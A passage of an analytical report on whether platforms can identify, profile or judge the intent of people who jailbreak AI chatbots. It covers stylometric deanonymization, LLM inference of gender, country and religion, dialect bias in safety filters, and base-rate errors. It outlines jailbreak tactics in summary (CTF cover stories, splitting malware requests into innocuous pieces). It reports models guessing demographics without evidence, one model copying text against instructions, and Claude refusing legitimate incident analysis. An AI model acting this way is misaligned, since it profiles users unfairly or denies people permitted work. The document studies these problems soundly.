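The strongest predictor of whether a model could identify a writer was its prior familiarity with them. The researchers gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, identified 92% of stories and 78% of public peer reviews by writers it rated as very familiar, but under 2% of texts by writers it rated as completely unfamiliar. For Reddit accounts, this rating predicted success better than how active the user was.

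More computation helps identify writers who are only a little familiar to the model. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated this way rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 19 such accounts, but today's limit on who can be identified is unlikely to last.

### When to believe a named author

The model also stated its confidence in each answer, which helped identify the correct ones. Across the stories, research papers, Reddit comments and public peer reviews, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or more. These figures exclude the ICML reviews.

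The 87% figure may not hold for people who attempt jailbreaks. Of every 1,000 answers in the study, the model gave about 250 with at least 25% confidence, of which about 217 were right and 33 were wrong. If recognisable writers were a tenth as common and the number of these errors stayed the same, there would be about 22 right answers for every 33 wrong ones, and the figure would fall to about 39%. But the model might be less confident about unfamiliar writers and make fewer of these errors. Only a test on people who attempt jailbreaks could establish the figure for them.

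Asking a model again is a poor way to check whether it has identified the right writer. The researchers gave Fable 5.2 the same Reddit comments five times, and for 404 of them it gave the same username every time. That username was wrong in 94 of those cases, or 23%.

Models identify writers partly by what they write about, not just by their style, and how much the topic helps depends on the kind of text. Opus 5.5 could name an author of 53% of 34 recent research papers from the title and abstract alone, by guessing who works on the problem, and 76% from the full text. It identified public peer reviewers 28% of the time from the review, but only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review. Some reviews contain obvious clues, such as citations of the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the public reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the others.

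### Linking accounts by what people write about

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, rely mainly on content. Deanonymization means working out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record. In one test they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The owners had linked the two publicly, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their method has four stages:

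1. Extract. A language model reads a user's posts and summarises personal details, such as jobs, schools and interests.

2. Search. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, and finds the 100 closest among about 89,000 forum accounts.

3. Reason. A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all. A stronger model then compares the chosen pair in detail.

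4. Calibrate. The system scores its confidence in the match and gives no answer if the score is below a chosen level.

With the confidence level set so that 99% of its guesses were right (99% precision), the system correctly found 45.1% of the people who had a matching account (its recall). The Search stage alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%.

Results on Reddit varied with how much information the posts contained. When the researchers split users' histories into two halves, a year apart, the method matched the halves for about a third of users from among 10,000 candidates, at 99% precision. When it had only people's opinions of films, recall fell to 2.8%. At 90% precision, recall was 48.1% for users with opinions on ten or more of the same films, compared with 3.1% for users with one film in common.

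In all these tests, every person had a matching account among the candidates. An investigator usually can't assume that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the precision when only a fraction π of people have a match:

precision = π × T ÷ (π × T + π × M + (1 − π) × F)

T is the recall, M is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it picks any account at all. Suppose, as an invented example, that T is 45%, M is 0.5% and F is 1%. The precision is 99% if everyone has a match but 31% if only one person in 100 does, even though T, M and F are the same.

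The researchers report that a simpler version of their method would still have 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is very uncertain because it requires a false-match rate of no more than about one in a million, and they tested only about 5,000 people without a match. Even one false match among them would have ruled out 90% precision, so there must have been none at that confidence level. But they could also have seen none if the true rate were as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%.

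One small experiment used text closer to chatbot conversations. Anthropic had published interviews in which an AI asked scientists about their work, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues gave information from 33 of the interviews to an AI agent with web access. They judged that the agent named nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, though they could not fully verify the matches. The result shows that people can reveal who they are to a chatbot without giving their name, although scientists describing their own research may be unusually easy to identify.

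### Rewriting and impersonation

Writers can use an AI model to disguise their style. Desai and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts while keeping their meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying authors fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on a set of unpublished peer reviews and from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on research papers. Rewriting gave little protection to authors the model knew very well. Of 34 stories by such authors, it attributed 32 correctly before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

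Having AI write the text from the start hides the writer better. A commercial detector classed 770 of the 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these.

The style then reveals only the AI model, and even that evidence can mislead. Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But only 39% of the texts it attributed to OpenAI were by OpenAI's models, because it also attributed many other companies' texts to OpenAI.

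Imitating a particular person is harder, at least for models from early 2026. Gupta and Ishihara chose 100 Amazon customers whose style was very consistent. They gave six models three reviews by each customer and asked for a new one in the same style about a different type of product. Five of the models produced a review close enough to pass as the customer's only 0% to 3% of the time.

The sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, and with each, the model's reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the customers' reviews, even though one set explicitly told it not to copy. Pasting someone else's sentences can therefore be enough to produce a match on an authorship test, which is a serious problem for anyone studying jailbreak prompts.

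More elaborate attacks may defeat authorship tests more often than simple ones. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2026 study by Zeng and Nini, in which simple instructions to GPT-4o did not defeat established tests, and a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues, in which AI rewriting defeated tests in up to 92% of attempts to disguise a writer and 78% of attempts to impersonate one. These findings are compatible because Alperin and colleagues used a more strategic attack.

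A model that already knows someone's writing may not need samples to imitate it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a community, and asked for two comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. For 45% of the 166 accounts that the model said it knew and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the target. It did so for none of the 149 accounts it neither knew nor had identified. A person or a different model might not have made the same mistake. But the people easiest to identify by style are also the easiest to frame, so a match with a well-known writer could mean that someone asked an AI to imitate them.

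### Whether the methods work on jailbreak prompts

No known study has examined the authorship of jailbreak prompts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* notes that, as far as its authors know, earlier uses of stylometry in language model security only tried to tell human writing from machine writing. Its system looks for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a harmless document by dividing the document into overlapping windows, measuring the style of each and searching for sudden changes. The same technique might separate a pasted jailbreak from the sender's own words, but it would not identify either writer.

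Research on criminal forums offers the nearest comparison. *SYSML* (2021) describes a method for linking the accounts of people who move between darknet markets, hidden websites that sell mostly illegal goods. Some of the easiest users to match were newcomers who posted the same message repeatedly, or numbered their posts until they reached a required minimum. They were easy to match because their posts were nearly identical, but another newcomer could have written the same ones. The method sometimes attributed posts to the wrong person when users mixed in quotations.

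Repetition and copying are both likely to distort style comparisons of jailbreak attempts. Someone who sends a refused prompt ten times with small changes will seem to have a very stable style. Copying is also common, and people who paste the same popular prompt will match one another.

Another obstacle is that many prompts are only a sentence or two long. The Reddit comments in Desai and colleagues' study had at least 200 words, and the Amazon reviews had about 700. Among the short stories, Fable 5.2 identified 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A long jailbreak prompt contains more evidence, but the sender may have written only one line of it and copied the rest from a public template.

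Role-play and translation change the habits that stylometry measures. A user who writes as a fictional professor may use longer sentences and rarer words. Translation software chooses the function words and the word order, so two strangers who use the same software could seem to write more alike than they do. None of the results above show how large these effects would be on prompts.

A shared topic can also create false matches. Two people who ask for the same forbidden thing will share vocabulary, and an AI model that compares their prompts may wrongly attribute them to one writer. Lermen and colleagues could treat shared interests as evidence because they had long histories covering many subjects. A few prompts about one subject provide much less of this evidence.

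A model can probably recognise the writing of only a few people who attempt jailbreaks. These are people who publish a lot under their own name or a stable pseudonym, including security researchers and prominent members of jailbreak communities. Other people copy their prompts, so a model might correctly recognise a well-known researcher's wording in a prompt that a stranger sent. An investigator who concluded that the researcher sent it would accuse the wrong person.

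An account's ordinary conversations are probably better evidence of who its user is than its jailbreak attempts. People have less reason to disguise a request for help with a job application, and over months such requests reveal their profession, city and interests. If the law lets a company search these conversations to identify users, the easiest people to identify will be those who confide most in the chatbot, whether or not they are dangerous.

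### The same wording from separate attackers

On June 15, 2026, the threat research team at Sysdig, a security company, reported attacks in which similar text came from more than one attacker. SecuriTricks' summary of the case, *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing and how to catch* (2026), refers to "multiple independent operators", and a later Sysdig briefing refers to "multiple attackers".

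The attackers wanted AI models to write code for breaking into known vulnerable software. To get past the models' safeguards, they presented the work as a legitimate security exercise. The models repeated this cover story in the code they wrote, in places such as passwords and session names, and the attackers used the code almost unchanged. Sysdig could therefore see traces of the prompts in attacks on real systems without access to anyone's chatbot account.

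Anyone who used the same excuse could get similar wording from a model, which explains the unusual phrases in both attacks more simply than a single group being behind them. The attackers might have learned the excuse from a common source or thought of it separately. The shared phrases are good evidence that they used the same kind of jailbreak but weak evidence that they knew each other.

### The missing test

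To test whether style can link jailbreakers, researchers would need prompts whose writers they know for certain. Public collections can't supply these, since several people may share one hashed network address. An experiment like that of Yu and colleagues, who watched 92 volunteers try to jailbreak GPT-3.5, would be a better starting point.

Each volunteer would use several accounts on different days and pursue several unrelated goals. They would write some attempts themselves, adapt others from public templates, and produce the rest with a persona, translation software or an AI assistant. They would also use the chatbot for ordinary tasks, so the researchers could test whether people are easier to identify from everyday conversations than from jailbreaks.

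The most important comparisons would be difficult ones, where attempts by the same person have different goals and templates, and attempts by different people often share both. A method that recognises only topics or templates would fail on these comparisons. The researchers should also compare any method with a simple program that finds copied text, because a method that can't beat that program isn't measuring style.

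Some accounts should have no match, as on a real platform. The main result would be how often the method wrongly links accounts that belong to different people, reported separately for copied, translated and AI-written prompts. To show with reasonable confidence that this happens less than once in 10,000 comparisons, researchers would need about 30,000 comparisons between different people's accounts without an error. 250 people with one account each would provide 31,125 pairs, but researchers would need many more volunteers in practice, because each person appears in 249 of those pairs and one person with a very ordinary style could cause many of the errors.

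## Guessing age, gender, nationality and language, and who bears the errors

An investigator who can't tell who wrote a prompt may still try to guess the person's age, gender and country. Language models make this easy, because anyone can paste in a conversation and ask. The model usually produces an answer, but its accuracy depends heavily on who the user is.

### What a model can guess from a long history

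Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested such guesses on people whose real traits they knew. In February 2026 they paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The donors reported their age and country in a survey, and the recruitment platform supplied their gender, which it recorded only as male or female. The histories contained about 1.2 million user messages, on the order of a thousand per person.

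Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the messages donors had sent to ChatGPT, most often about work, education, habits or moods. Before testing any guesses, the researchers used the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to remove messages in which people stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They also excluded anyone with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057 users: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

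The same model then guessed each person's traits from the remaining messages. It chose from four age brackets and two genders but could name any country. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, so some country guesses may rest on users mentioning where they live.

The study scores the guesses by F1, which combines precision (here, the share of guesses naming a group that are right) with recall (the share of the group's members that the model identifies). It is high only if both are high:

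F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A weighted F1 averages each group's score in proportion to the group's size, and a perfect score is 1. Zaman and Garimella compared the model with two simpler methods: giving everybody the most common answer, and using a statistical program trained on the vocabulary, style and topics of other people in the study.

| Trait | Most common answer | Statistical program | Language model |
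|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was far better than either method at guessing country, but at guessing age it barely beat the statistical program.

With only the first 5% of a person's messages, it scored 0.70 for country and 0.71 for gender. That 5% averaged about 50 messages, from ordinary conversations about things like studies, money and health. A single hostile prompt contains much less information about a person, so there is little reason to expect similar scores from one. The donors were also younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries.

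### Whom the averages leave out

The model scored 0.76 for gender, but it was much less accurate for women than for men. It correctly identified 623 of the 697 men but only 181 of the 360 women, about as many women as a coin toss would have. It misclassified 165 women as men and apparently gave no usable answer for the other 14.

The arithmetic shows where those errors went. The model also took 56 men for women, so its precision for women was 181 ÷ 237, or 0.76. Its recall was 181 ÷ 360, or 0.50. Together these give women an F1 of 0.61. The men's F1 was 0.84, and there were nearly twice as many men:

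weighted F1 = (360 × 0.61 + 697 × 0.84) ÷ 1,057 = 0.76

The average score can improve while the guesses about women stay almost as bad. In a subgroup of 212 Indian donors, 38 of them women, the weighted F1 for gender was 0.88, but the model still identified only 53% of the women. The score improved partly because the model identified more of the men, but much of the improvement came from having so few women to misclassify. From the same histories, the model also guessed religion (0.71) and voting preference (0.52), which European privacy law protects more strictly than most personal data.

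The model identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. They made up less than 6% of the sample, so missing all of them could lower the weighted score by at most 0.056.

The model correctly identified the country of 95% of the people in India and 81% of those in Brazil, but only 75% in Nigeria and 53% in Pakistan. When it answered "Pakistan" it was right 98% of the time, so an investigator who checked only precision would miss how often it failed to identify people there. Of the model's 200 wrong or unusable answers, 113 were the United States or the United Kingdom. Its 88% precision for India implies that it also placed about 60 people from the other three countries there. More messages did not always help, as the model placed 94% of Brazilians correctly from the first quarter of their histories but 81% from the whole. The paper does not explain this drop.

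Zaman and Garimella also analysed 600 of the explanations the model gave with its guesses. The model repeatedly linked technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and modern interests with young people. A model's explanation doesn't always give the real reason for its answer, but these associations fit the errors well.

Nobody has run this test on jailbreakers. Their prompts are often technical and in English, so a model with these habits would probably guess that many of them are young Western men. An investigator who already pictures hackers that way might take the guess as confirmation. The guess would give a false profile to anyone it doesn't fit, and even a correct guess would take away some privacy.

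### Answers without evidence

A model may guess even when the text contains no evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before going on a cruise. None contained names, pronouns or cultural references. The researchers asked each model to infer the writer's gender, race, social status and education, and whether the writer lived in a city or the countryside. Each trait had two possible values, and the researchers counted "unknown" as declining to guess, the only response they considered correct.

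GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones. Most models tended to describe the writer as male, white, well-off, urban and highly educated, but the defaults varied. In one part of the study, GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male" for 157 questions and "female" for 53, while Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "female" more often. For the cruise question, one model guessed that the writer was a woman because it associated women with planning holidays in advance.

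Some of these guesses will be right. If most people in a country live in cities, and rural people ask about cruises just as often as urban people do, then most people who ask about cruises will be urban. But the likelihood ratio is 1, so the question adds no evidence about where the user lives. The guess reflects only the model's assumption about the population, and an investigator may mistake it for a finding about the user.

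The models in this test are now old. Panda and colleagues also explicitly asked them to guess, so the results don't show that models profile users unprompted, but an investigator would probably ask in much the same way. When the researchers told the models to decline if they lacked evidence, most of the guesses about gender and race disappeared, but guesses about education were more persistent.

### A first language is not a nationality

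Native-language identification is the task of inferring a writer's first language from text they wrote in another language. For example, native speakers of Japanese, Chinese and Korean, which have no articles, tend to use fewer articles in English.

In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 450 English essays by learners, 50 for each of nine first languages. They hid names, places, nationalities and foreign words so that the topic would not reveal the writer's first language, then asked GPT-4o to pick it from the nine. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

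| Version of the essay | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Errors corrected by a human expert | 85.1% |
| Grammar corrected freely by GPT-4o mini | 64.9% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 28.7% |

Correcting the errors made little difference, so the method must also pick up word choice and phrasing. One Hindi speaker kept writing "As we know", which may be a habit from school essays in South Asia. GPT-4o guessed Hindi until the paraphrase removed most of these phrases, and then guessed Chinese with low confidence.

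When they lacked evidence, GPT-4o often guessed Spanish and Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model, often guessed Chinese, instead of answering "other". An investigator's choice of model could therefore determine whether a polished jailbreak prompt seems to come from a Spanish or a Chinese speaker.

Even the figure for unedited essays would probably be lower on a platform, because the essays averaged 193 words, all nine languages were equally common, and none of the writers was a native English speaker. Experienced writers also leave fewer traces of their first language than learners do. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained a model to sort the abstracts of research papers into eight language groups. It classified 73% of papers from 2015 or earlier correctly, and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before chatbots were common, perhaps because machine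 translation had improved. A second model misclassified British writers increasingly often, mostly as Americans.

Utami and Sasano's method of labelling papers shows how easily language and nationality are confused. Because they did not know the authors' first languages, they had a model guess each author's country of origin from the name and kept the guess if it matched the country of the author's institution. They then assigned that country's main official language. They acknowledge that this label may be wrong for someone with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States. Their classifier may also have learned national habits of academic writing unrelated to first language.

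Equating native language with nationality is tolerable for sorting thousands of papers but a poor basis for judging one person. A native Spanish speaker could be Mexican, Colombian, Spanish or a US citizen from Texas. Many Indians grow up speaking a language other than Hindi, and many native Mandarin speakers are citizens of Taiwan, Singapore or Western countries. People can also change citizenship without changing how they write. Language alone is very weak evidence that someone works for a state.

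The method can still be useful when the text is long and unedited and the list of plausible languages is short. For instance, it might cast doubt on an account owner's claim to have grown up speaking English. But anyone can have an AI model rewrite a jailbreak prompt before sending it, and someone trying to hide has the most reason to do so.

### Filters that flag some people's writing more

Investigators seldom read conversations at random. Automated filters often select the ones they see, as they did for some of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study. If a filter is sensitive to how people write, some groups will face more scrutiny before anyone has tried to guess who they are.

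Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review the older evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human judgement was part of the cause, as people labelling the tweets were significantly less likely to call one offensive if they knew its probable dialect. The names of groups also appear often in abusive training examples, so a filter can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

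*How AI Fails* (2025) examines a toxicity model that wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard English at almost every threshold, so changing the threshold doesn't necessarily remove the difference. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best-performing emotion detection models falsely detected anger and disgust more often in African American English, and falsely detected joy less often. An investigator who asks a model whether a user sounds hostile may therefore get an answer that depends on the user's dialect.

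*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied how filters for image generators treat prompts in different English dialects. GPT-5.4 rewrote 4,616 prompts, about half of them harmless, in five dialects. For one prompt, which described a laptop on an unmade bed, an open-source filter called NSFW-T gave a toxicity score of 0.07 in standard American English and 0.69 in African American English.

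*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a filter for AI prompts in 46 languages and reports its error rates by language group. The last column of the table below gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the share of harmful prompts flagged divided by the share of harmless prompts flagged.

| Filter and language | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
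| NSFW-T, standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 4.6 |
| NSFW-T, African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 2.7 |
| NSFW-T, Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 1.7 |
| HaloGuard (smaller version), English | 4.3% | 90.5% | 21 |
| HaloGuard (smaller version), Indic languages | 68.5% | 94.2% | 1.4 |
| HaloGuard (smaller version), Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 91.3% | 1.5 |

If 1% of prompts in each language were harmful, about 17.5% of the English prompts that HaloGuard flagged would be harmful. For Indic languages such as Hindi and Bengali, the share would be 1.4%, barely above the 1% expected from picking prompts at random.

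Part of HaloGuard's gap may come from the tests, because the English figures are from public benchmarks and those for other languages are from the developers' own translated prompts. The developers identify the training data as a likely cause. An early version was trained on translated harmful prompts without matching harmless ones, so it treated any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today". Adding harmless translations only partly solved the problem. Script can't be the whole explanation, since Vietnamese, Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog use the Latin alphabet and are in one of the two worst-performing groups.

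Kim and colleagues checked whether NSFW-T was just reacting to unfamiliar spelling. They added random typos to the standard English prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos did not have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialect. Retraining it on equal numbers of examples from each dialect removed the gap. However, a model wrote the dialect prompts, and real speakers may write differently.

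Some filters flag the less common dialect less often than standard English. NSFW-T wrongly flagged 8% of harmless prompts in Jamaican English, about half its rate for standard English. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 30% of harmful prompts in standard English but 25% in Jamaican English. In tests on African languages reported in *AfriGuard* (2026), the Llama Guard and WildGuard filters tended to miss more harm than other filters did, while the others were more likely to flag harmless prompts.

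A filter can seem fair to speakers of a language because it handles that language poorly and so flags less of it. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in eleven languages on hateful statements that contained no slurs or swear words, and on harmless ones that looked like hate speech, such as a post condemning a slur. The larger version of Qwen3Guard had its lowest rate of false alarms in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, where it flagged 19.9% of the harmless texts. But it also missed 77.1% of the hateful ones, compared with 8.6% in English. These rates would be different in ordinary traffic, because the texts were deliberately difficult and the system is mainly meant to check requests to chatbots.

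Small tests can also exaggerate the gaps between languages. If a filter wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless texts in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests 100 texts per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average, even though the filter treats all ten languages alike.

Newer language models still misjudge posts that mention certain groups, even when given a written policy. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a definition of hate speech and 500 social media posts. Of the 137 posts that mentioned one of eight groups without being hateful, the model called 41% hate speech. It mislabeled 9 of 11 such posts mentioning Jews, 11 of 19 mentioning Islam and 4 of 29 mentioning women. Some of these posts were offensive in other ways, and the paper gives no rate for posts that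 mention no group, so it is unclear how much the group's name contributed to the errors.

Adding ten rules learned from earlier mistakes cut the overall rate to 17%. On another dataset, a similar set of rules raised the rate from 2 of 27 posts to 5 of 27, because those rules were mainly meant to catch hate speech that the model had missed.

A jailbreak investigator should expect similar mistakes. A user who asks a chatbot to explain a slur or translate an abusive message they received may look like someone trying to produce abuse. If the company records each flag, that user could build up a suspicious history without having done anything wrong.

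### Counting offenders by country

Findings also depend on where investigators look. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 accounts on a platform, and one in 1,000 is harmful in both. Investigators check 10,000 random accounts in the first country and 1,000 in the second, perhaps because they speak the first country's language or a government has warned them about it. Even if they recognise every harmful account they check, they will find about ten in the first country and one in the second. A list of findings by country would make the first look ten times worse.

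Now suppose they divide the next year's 11,000 checks in proportion to those findings. They will again check 10,000 accounts in the first country and 1,000 in the second, and again find about ten and one. These results will seem to justify the division, although the rate is the same in both countries. If they shift more of the checks to the first country, the gap between the two counts will grow.

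Dividing findings by checks gives the right answer here, one in 1,000 for both countries, because the investigators chose accounts at random within each country. Real investigators follow leads, so they will also have more findings per check for a country about which they receive better tips.

A platform could estimate the true rates by checking a random sample of accounts from each country in the same way. Rare harms would require large samples. If one account in 1,000 were harmful, investigators would need to check about 3,000 accounts for a 95% chance of finding one. They would have to examine the private conversations of people who were nearly all innocent.

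Wrong guesses about country also distort the counts. If Zaman and Garimella had counted their donors by the model's guesses, they would have found about 103 people in Pakistan instead of 190, and about 490 in India instead of 456. They would also have counted 113 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the study had no donors.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable flags

A platform that wants to treat groups equally could aim for equal false positive rates, so that harmless users in every group face the same risk of a flag, or for equal predictive value, so that the same share of flagged accounts in every group is harmful. It usually can't achieve both if harmful accounts are more common in one group.

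In an example with invented numbers, a filter flags 80% of harmful accounts and 5% of harmless ones in two groups of 10,000:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful accounts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmless accounts | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Harmful accounts flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 450 | 490 |
| Predictive value | 64% | 25% |

The false positive rates are equal, but a flagged account is much more likely to be harmless in group B than in group A. To raise group B's predictive value to 64% while still catching 160 harmful accounts, the platform would have to cut false flags in that group from 490 to 90. Group B's false positive rate would then be 0.9%, and harmless users in group A would be more than five times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

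Bayes' rule explains the conflict. The prior odds that an account is harmful are 1 to 9 in group A and 1 to 49 in group B, so equal predictive value requires a likelihood ratio 5.4 times higher in group B. If the false positive rates stay equal, the filter has to catch 5.4 times as large a share of the harmful accounts in group B as in group A. The platform could do this by catching 80% in group B and only 15% in group A, but it would then miss most of group A's harmful accounts. A filter that never flagged harmless accounts would avoid the conflict, but no real filter achieves this.

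The better choice depends partly on what a flag leads to. If the platform closes flagged accounts automatically, a higher false positive rate for a group means more of its harmless users lose their accounts. If a flag only triggers human review, predictive value matters too, because the reviewer needs to know how often flags are wrong in each group. Neither measure counts the harm a filter misses, which is why the Hindi results above looked so good on false positives alone.

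A platform must also check its evidence that the groups differ. Group A may appear to have five times as many harmful accounts only because investigators have searched it more thoroughly. If the platform accepts more false flags in group A because of this apparent difference, the group's harmless members will bear the errors caused by uneven searching.

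## Inferring intent and danger

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to take apart some malware and explain how it steals passwords. The person could be a criminal who wants to improve the malware, an employee of a company it has infected, a student with an assignment, or a hobbyist who found it on an old laptop. If the chatbot refuses, any of them may try a jailbreak, and the platform has to decide whether the person is dangerous.

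凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a case in which safeguards treated defenders as attackers. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's Claude, but Claude's safeguards refused many of the requests. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

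### Why people attempt jailbreaks

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models and posting the results. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The participants' jobs ranged from research scientist and penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses) to artist, game designer and inventory worker at a cannabis farm, and at least one participant had no job.

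Most of them attacked models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. They were curious about what a model would do, or found its answers funny. Many also worried about what could go wrong if nobody exposed the weaknesses. Some did it for work or hoped to be hired to do it, and many mentioned social credit. One had posted a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw.

Some people played games with a fixed goal, such as getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. A player who asks for the recipe wants to beat the safeguards and may have no use for the answer.

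The participants said they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell them about crimes. The researchers also recruited people who shared their attacks openly, and they define red teaming as non-malicious. The interviews are therefore good evidence that harmless motives are varied, but they can't show what share of jailbreakers have them.

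Money is another lawful motive. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the security company relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. Developers sometimes pay for attacks on their own products too. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced one such program, open by invitation only.

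Many red teamers have no invitation to test a model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope in only 27% of cases, compared with 91% for breaches of ordinary security goals. A person who attacks a model without permission may have had nobody to ask, so the lack of permission is weak evidence of bad intent.

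A person's past may not help much in judging intent or danger either. Pliny the Prompter, the pseudonymous subject of VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, had never jailbroken anything until about nine months before the interview.

### The request, the purpose and the act

A platform that calls a user dangerous may be making any of three claims. The first is that the request was harmful, meaning that a good answer could help someone cause harm. An investigator can often judge this from the text. The second is that the person meant harm, which depends on a purpose they may never have stated. The third is that the person will act, a prediction that depends on their ability, opportunity and persistence as well as their purpose.

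The uncertainties multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator is 90% sure a request was harmful, that 30% of people who make such harmful requests mean harm, and that 10% of those would go on to act. The probability that this person made a harmful request, meant harm and will act is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.7%

An investigator who reports "90% confidence" without saying which claim it refers to could lead a reader to overestimate the danger more than thirtyfold.

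Harmful requests also differ in who could get hurt. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned phone scams and automated hacking, which have victims, but also cheating on homework and tax evasion. One participant thought it hardly mattered if a private chatbot said something rude to the person who had provoked it.

The calculation above covers only people who make harmful requests, and some dangerous people avoid making them. In an October 2025 threat report, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests its models refused. The developer instead asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Someone who read only those requests could have thought them harmless.

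It is just as easy to mistake a harmless user for an attacker. OpenAI estimated in the same report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out, so a user who pastes in a fraudulent message may well be its intended victim.

Platforms sometimes act without knowing a user's purpose. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off biology researchers without knowing whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. They had reportedly evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Hiding their location is weak evidence of bad intent, since ordinary users in unsupported regions do it too. Hiding their purpose is stronger evidence, although a legitimate researcher might also do it to avoid a mistaken refusal.

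### How often a flag would be right

Automated monitors have become good at recognising harmful requests, but most of the people they flag could still be harmless. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Reflection AI built for its own model. This small program reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word or part of a word, and gives a running score for how harmful the activity seems.

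The researchers tested the monitor on transcripts of AI agents doing computer work. A language model had divided each transcript into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled them harmful or safe. The researchers set the alarm level so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless transcripts. At that level it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. A language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

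To see what this could mean for people, assume that the monitor flags 93.1% of malicious users and 5% of harmless ones. Assume also that one user in 1,000 is malicious. Neither assumption comes from the study, which measured chunks and transcripts and did not estimate how many users are malicious. On a platform with a million users, the results would be:

| | Malicious users | Harmless users | Share who are malicious |
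|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
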